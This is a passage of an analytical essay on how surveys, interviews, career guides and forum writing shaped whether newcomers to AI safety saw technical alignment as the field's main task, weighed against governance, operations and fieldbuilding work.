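The Effective Altruism Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers more people but has the same limitation. In one edition, about 3,000 people rated a list of causes that included "AI risk" as a single item. It was among the three highest rated, with global poverty and biosecurity. In the edition that Moss and Schmiess reported, the item was "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence". They found that people more engaged in the movement gave more support to causes concerned with the long-term future. People might learn these priorities as they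 become more involved, or those who don't share them might drift away.

Some evidence suggests that readers don't simply adopt a guide's priorities. 80,000 Hours reports that 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. It had ranked AI first for eight years by then, yet *EA Survey 2024* reports that animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. If so many people could disagree with 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems, they could also disagree with what it implied about alignment.

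A future survey could come much closer to an answer by asking people how much of the danger from AI would remain if researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align it, and which kind of work most needs one more person. Someone could consistently answer "very little" to the first question and "governance" to the second.

### Surveys and interviews of people in the field

People who already work on AI risk have answered more detailed questions. The most relevant study, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), reports on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI might arrive, how it could go wrong and what the AI safety community should do. Many held what the interviewer called "traditional" views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But more of them opposed these views than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed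 more divided than an outsider might think.

An outsider who took the traditional view to be the field's agreed position could easily have concluded that alignment was the main task. The experts' answers don't settle whether it was, because believing that misaligned AI is the main threat doesn't determine how to respond to it. One reader of the results noticed two camps among the experts who criticized the field, one of which wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies and to focus more on policy.

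Some studies sampled people who had already chosen a kind of work. In October and November 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people whom its team believed to know about AI governance and its long-term importance, and 107 replied. The team saw a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field and hoped the answers would reduce it. The respondents could say a lot about what governance should aim for, but they were a poor sample for finding out whether newcomers overlooked governance, because they had not overlooked it themselves.

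Employers have yet another view of the field. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which 80,000 Hours helped run, covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism organisations and seven from other organisations. Respondents said which skills would be most valuable in the near future and how much different kinds of hire were worth. Like a ranking of jobs, their answers are about shortages, so they don't show how important respondents thought alignment was.

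*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) is about research on humans in AI safety and ethics. Its 17 interviewees had worked in the field for an average of 4.7 years, and most came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The researchers classed six as technical, five as sociotechnical, four as governance and two as normative, so seven fell outside the usual categories of technical safety and governance. These counts are weak evidence of how common each area is, because the researchers sought variety and the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research on humans.

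Recent entrants have described how hard it was to get into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 new interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields that included technology, policy, law, operations and communications, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. If any of them believed that AI safety was only for mathematicians, it evidently didn't deter them. Their difficulties seem to have been at least partly about the nature of the field and the jobs they wanted.

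Among people who took an AI alignment course in 2022, the share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. The course had "alignment" in its name and the organisers counted jobs in "AI safety", so the figure doesn't show whether graduates thought the two were the same thing.

### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Social scientists have studied how people come to share the field's ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They treat career advice as one of the ways the community attracts people and passes on its beliefs.

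The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI), and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers about making them safer. Ahmed and her colleagues write that this approximates a real path. Every job-related step is technical, but they invented the student to introduce their subject, so the example can't show how many people took that path.

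*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the paper, the researchers found close-knit networks with a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. If this is right, a newcomer who checked a career guide against a forum and a reading list might have been hearing from the same people each time.

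In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said her team started with the grants made by the FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. The recruits they noticed had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

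She also said that people in the community think AGI could bring about a utopia if they can align it with human values, and fear that misalignment could end human existence. This is close to the idea that alignment is the main task. However, a notice for a talk by Ahmed at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy calls alignment a "sub-field" of AI safety. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first is about where people think the danger comes from and the second is about how researchers divide their work. The notice also mentions a companion project on what people who work on alignment do.

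The community recruited for policy too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast discussion with Ahmed and others, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that nonprofits associated with effective altruism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He was criticizing the spending, which he thought crowded out other views of AI. It also means that by 2024 a newcomer with no interest in mathematics could find a well-funded way into AI risk work.

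Ahmed added that people wearing effective altruism merchandise would tell her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas, so even membership is only a rough guide to what someone believes.

The study has several limits as evidence about career guides. One fund's grants are not a random sample of the field, and a fund with different priorities might have led the team to more lawyers. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf, who co-edited it, said that some of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere because reviewers thought them too negative. Ahmed also has strong views, and told UCLA DataX that policymakers should listen to experts on the social side of AI "equally, if not first, over technical experts". These limits don't disprove her observation about the recruits' degrees, which fits the technical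 majority in the headcounts.

The larger problem is that her team wanted to know how forums, books, money and advice together sustain the community, which doesn't require separating their effects. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalist's article in Transformer, similarly describes researchers building an "intellectual ecosystem" apart from universities. A student in such an ecosystem could learn that alignment comes first without opening a career guide.

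### What Hilton and Todd said

In 2022 Hilton called AI safety "(rightly) a very technical field". The word "rightly" suggests that he approved of the emphasis, so the remark is fair evidence of what one guide writer believed. But he made it in a comment under a forum post, and most readers of the profile on the 80,000 Hours website would never have seen it. Those who did could have taken it as a slip, as a description of the two-thirds of the field who did technical research, or as his real opinion.

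In May 2026, Benjamin Todd said in an 80,000 Hours interview that "historically it's easy to feel like AI means 'the alignment challenge'". He said people then come to think that technical researchers have to solve that challenge and that nobody else can do much. He wanted them to think instead of a transformation of every part of society. Todd was describing what people believe, which is less clear from the short summary by Qureshi (2026).

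Todd then said that misalignment and loss of control were still probably the most important and neglected risks. Qureshi left this out of the short summary, although the full passage appears further down the same page. Someone who read only the summary might think Todd now considered alignment less important. He rejected the inference that, because misalignment is the biggest risk, only technical researchers are useful.

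Todd gave several reasons for rejecting it. He said that concentration of power is largely a problem for social scientists and people who understand geopolitics, and that protection against engineered pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it admired what they were short of, many named operations staff, including managers, accountants, recruiters and people to find offices. Todd also said that communications was a huge bottleneck and that policy and government still needed many more people.

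As a co-founder who had spent 15 years on career advice, Todd was well placed to know what people commonly believed. But "it's easy to feel" doesn't identify who felt that way or where they got the idea. He might have been thinking of readers of the 2017 profile, of people who had only read *Superintelligence*, or of himself. He was also promoting a book with advice for almost anyone, which gave him a reason to begin by telling listeners that they had underestimated how much they could do.

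Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours put out a "mini call to action" on AI in 2015 or 2016, and said that people who followed it are now often senior in nonprofits, safety research teams or governments. Some of the first people to act on the advice must therefore have gone into policy, at a time when the written guides stressed technical research most. But Todd would naturally remember the people who did well, and he didn't say how many went into each kind of work.

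Todd also described Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team and later moved to AI ethics and policy. She became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She entered policy early, and her route didn't depend on technical research. Todd chose her as an example of someone who became interested in a new subject, so her story isn't evidence of a typical career.

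### Writers correcting a common belief

*Techies Wanted*, a forum post written after California's AI safety bill SB 1047 failed, tells people with technical backgrounds that, "contrary to what many people assume", most of the policy roles it describes don't need an extensive political background or unusually good social skills. Someone who sees themselves as "STEM-y", or not a "politics person", may have dismissed governance too hastily.

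The author's main argument is that policy lacked technical detail. President Biden's executive order on AI required agencies to produce guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, but it still wasn't clear what those guidelines should contain. The author had also heard of an influential policymaker who didn't know that people can modify a trained model with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker came to support restricting the public release of some models. An engineer who could explain such things might change a law without doing original research.

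The post draws little distinction between technical safety and governance work. Its technical research includes model testing, ways to track computing power, information security and forecasting, all meant to support policy. One of its less obvious suggestions is to build software that lets outside researchers study a model without obtaining a copy of it. That would remove one objection to rules against releasing models, which is that they hold back safety research.

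The author says much of alignment research could also fit this description, since a researcher's plan might depend on a law requiring companies to use the method once it is ready. On that view, alignment researchers also supply material for governance.

Technical people may still have thought that governance mattered a great deal, but that other people should do it. The post says that enthusiasm for policy had grown substantially in the AI safety community over the previous couple of years, and that it may already have been common knowledge that technical people could help with testing. It tries to correct a belief about personal fit, which the older guides could have encouraged without ranking alignment above governance.

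Two other writers thought the problem was the focus on research in general. In a 2025 post, Chris Clay argued that AI safety training programmes were designed too much for researchers. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, leaders of AI safety organisations broadly agreed that research was not the most neglected career, yet nearly all the entry programmes were for researchers. These programmes also give researchers an advantage when they apply for other jobs. Gertler, reviewing fieldbuilding, made the complaint mentioned earlier that people think only of research and policy.

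These writers had quite different beliefs in mind, and a person could hold most of them whatever they thought about alignment:

| Source of the correction | Belief it addresses | What the believer might think about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, May 2026 | AI risk is a technical challenge, and few others can help | It is the main task |
| *Techies Wanted* | Policy work is for people with political backgrounds | It is the main task, or one of several |
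| Clay, 2025 | Research is the normal way into the field | It is the main task, or one of several |
| Podcast description of Gertler's review, April 2026 | The field consists of research and policy | It is probably one of several |

Todd's remark and the description of Gertler's review came from 80,000 Hours less than a month apart. Todd said people overlook everything except technical research, but according to the description, they already know about policy and overlook fieldbuilding. Each may be true of a different audience, but they can't both be true of most people.

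A correction shows that its author thought a mistake was common enough to correct, but not that the author had measured how common it was. It is even weaker evidence of what caused the mistake. The people who write corrections also tend to be recruiting, and recruiters for unpopular jobs often say that people misunderstand the work, sometimes correctly. *Techies Wanted* encourages technical people to consider governance. Gertler wanted more fieldbuilders. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, openly encourages readers to take up the kind of work that its author helps to fund.

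### Newcomers' own accounts

Warnings against believing that only technical work counts seem to be much more common than first-person accounts of getting that belief from a guide. This may mean that few people came to believe it. But those who did and then left the field would have little reason to write about it on a forum for people who stayed, and those who became happy alignment researchers might see nothing to complain about.

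*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* (2022) gives a second-hand account of newcomers who hadn't formed a view. A careers adviser's young clients wanted to be told what to do and felt unable to judge which parts of AI safety needed help. The post's author worried that career advisers were moving newcomers too quickly into a few favoured causes, including AI safety. These clients would probably have accepted either technical safety or governance if an adviser had recommended it. A sentence in a guide or the order of a list could therefore have mattered a good deal to their choice, even if they never formed a particular belief about alignment.

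Another person, who was planning a career some time after the autumn of 2018, listed 50 possible next steps and found the list overwhelming. It covered operations, general research, "technical and strategic AI work", grantmaking, community building, earning to give and research into which causes matter most. The person credited an 80,000 Hours decision tool with getting them to rank the ideas early on. They had evidently read quite a lot of the organisation's material, since they linked to its problem profiles and job board, yet they still listed technical and strategic work together. The case shows that the early guides could leave someone with a broad view of the options, though a careful planner who wrote up the experience for others is hardly a typical reader.

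Some readers remembered the method. In the discussion of the 2021–2022 review, a reader who had found the 2017 career guide very useful suggested that it worked because it taught "skills and approaches, rather than object level views". Such a reader might learn to compare jobs by importance, neglectedness and fit but not remember what the guide said about AI.

Complaints about 80,000 Hours have often concerned its choice of problems. In *Request for input* (October 2022), Ardenlk asked on behalf of 80,000 Hours how it had influenced the effective altruism community over the previous two years. One well-supported reply said that it had pushed aside causes unrelated to the long-term future, and that people who cared about global health or animals felt devalued. Someone with that complaint would have seen both alignment researchers and AI policy staff as benefiting from the focus on the long-term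 future.

Other readers had missed the emphasis on AI altogether. A charity evaluator who had followed effective altruism for years wrote that they had not realised how much 80,000 Hours concentrated on AGI until they started working in the movement. They said that the homepage didn't mention it, and that someone who clicked on "Start here" had to read 22 paragraphs before finding that the organisation put existential risks ahead of other causes. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that the page on the world's most pressing problems openly ranked AI first. Both descriptions could be accurate, since many people never reach that page. A reader who came for general advice and didn't notice that AI was at the top of the list would not have learned where alignment belonged within it.
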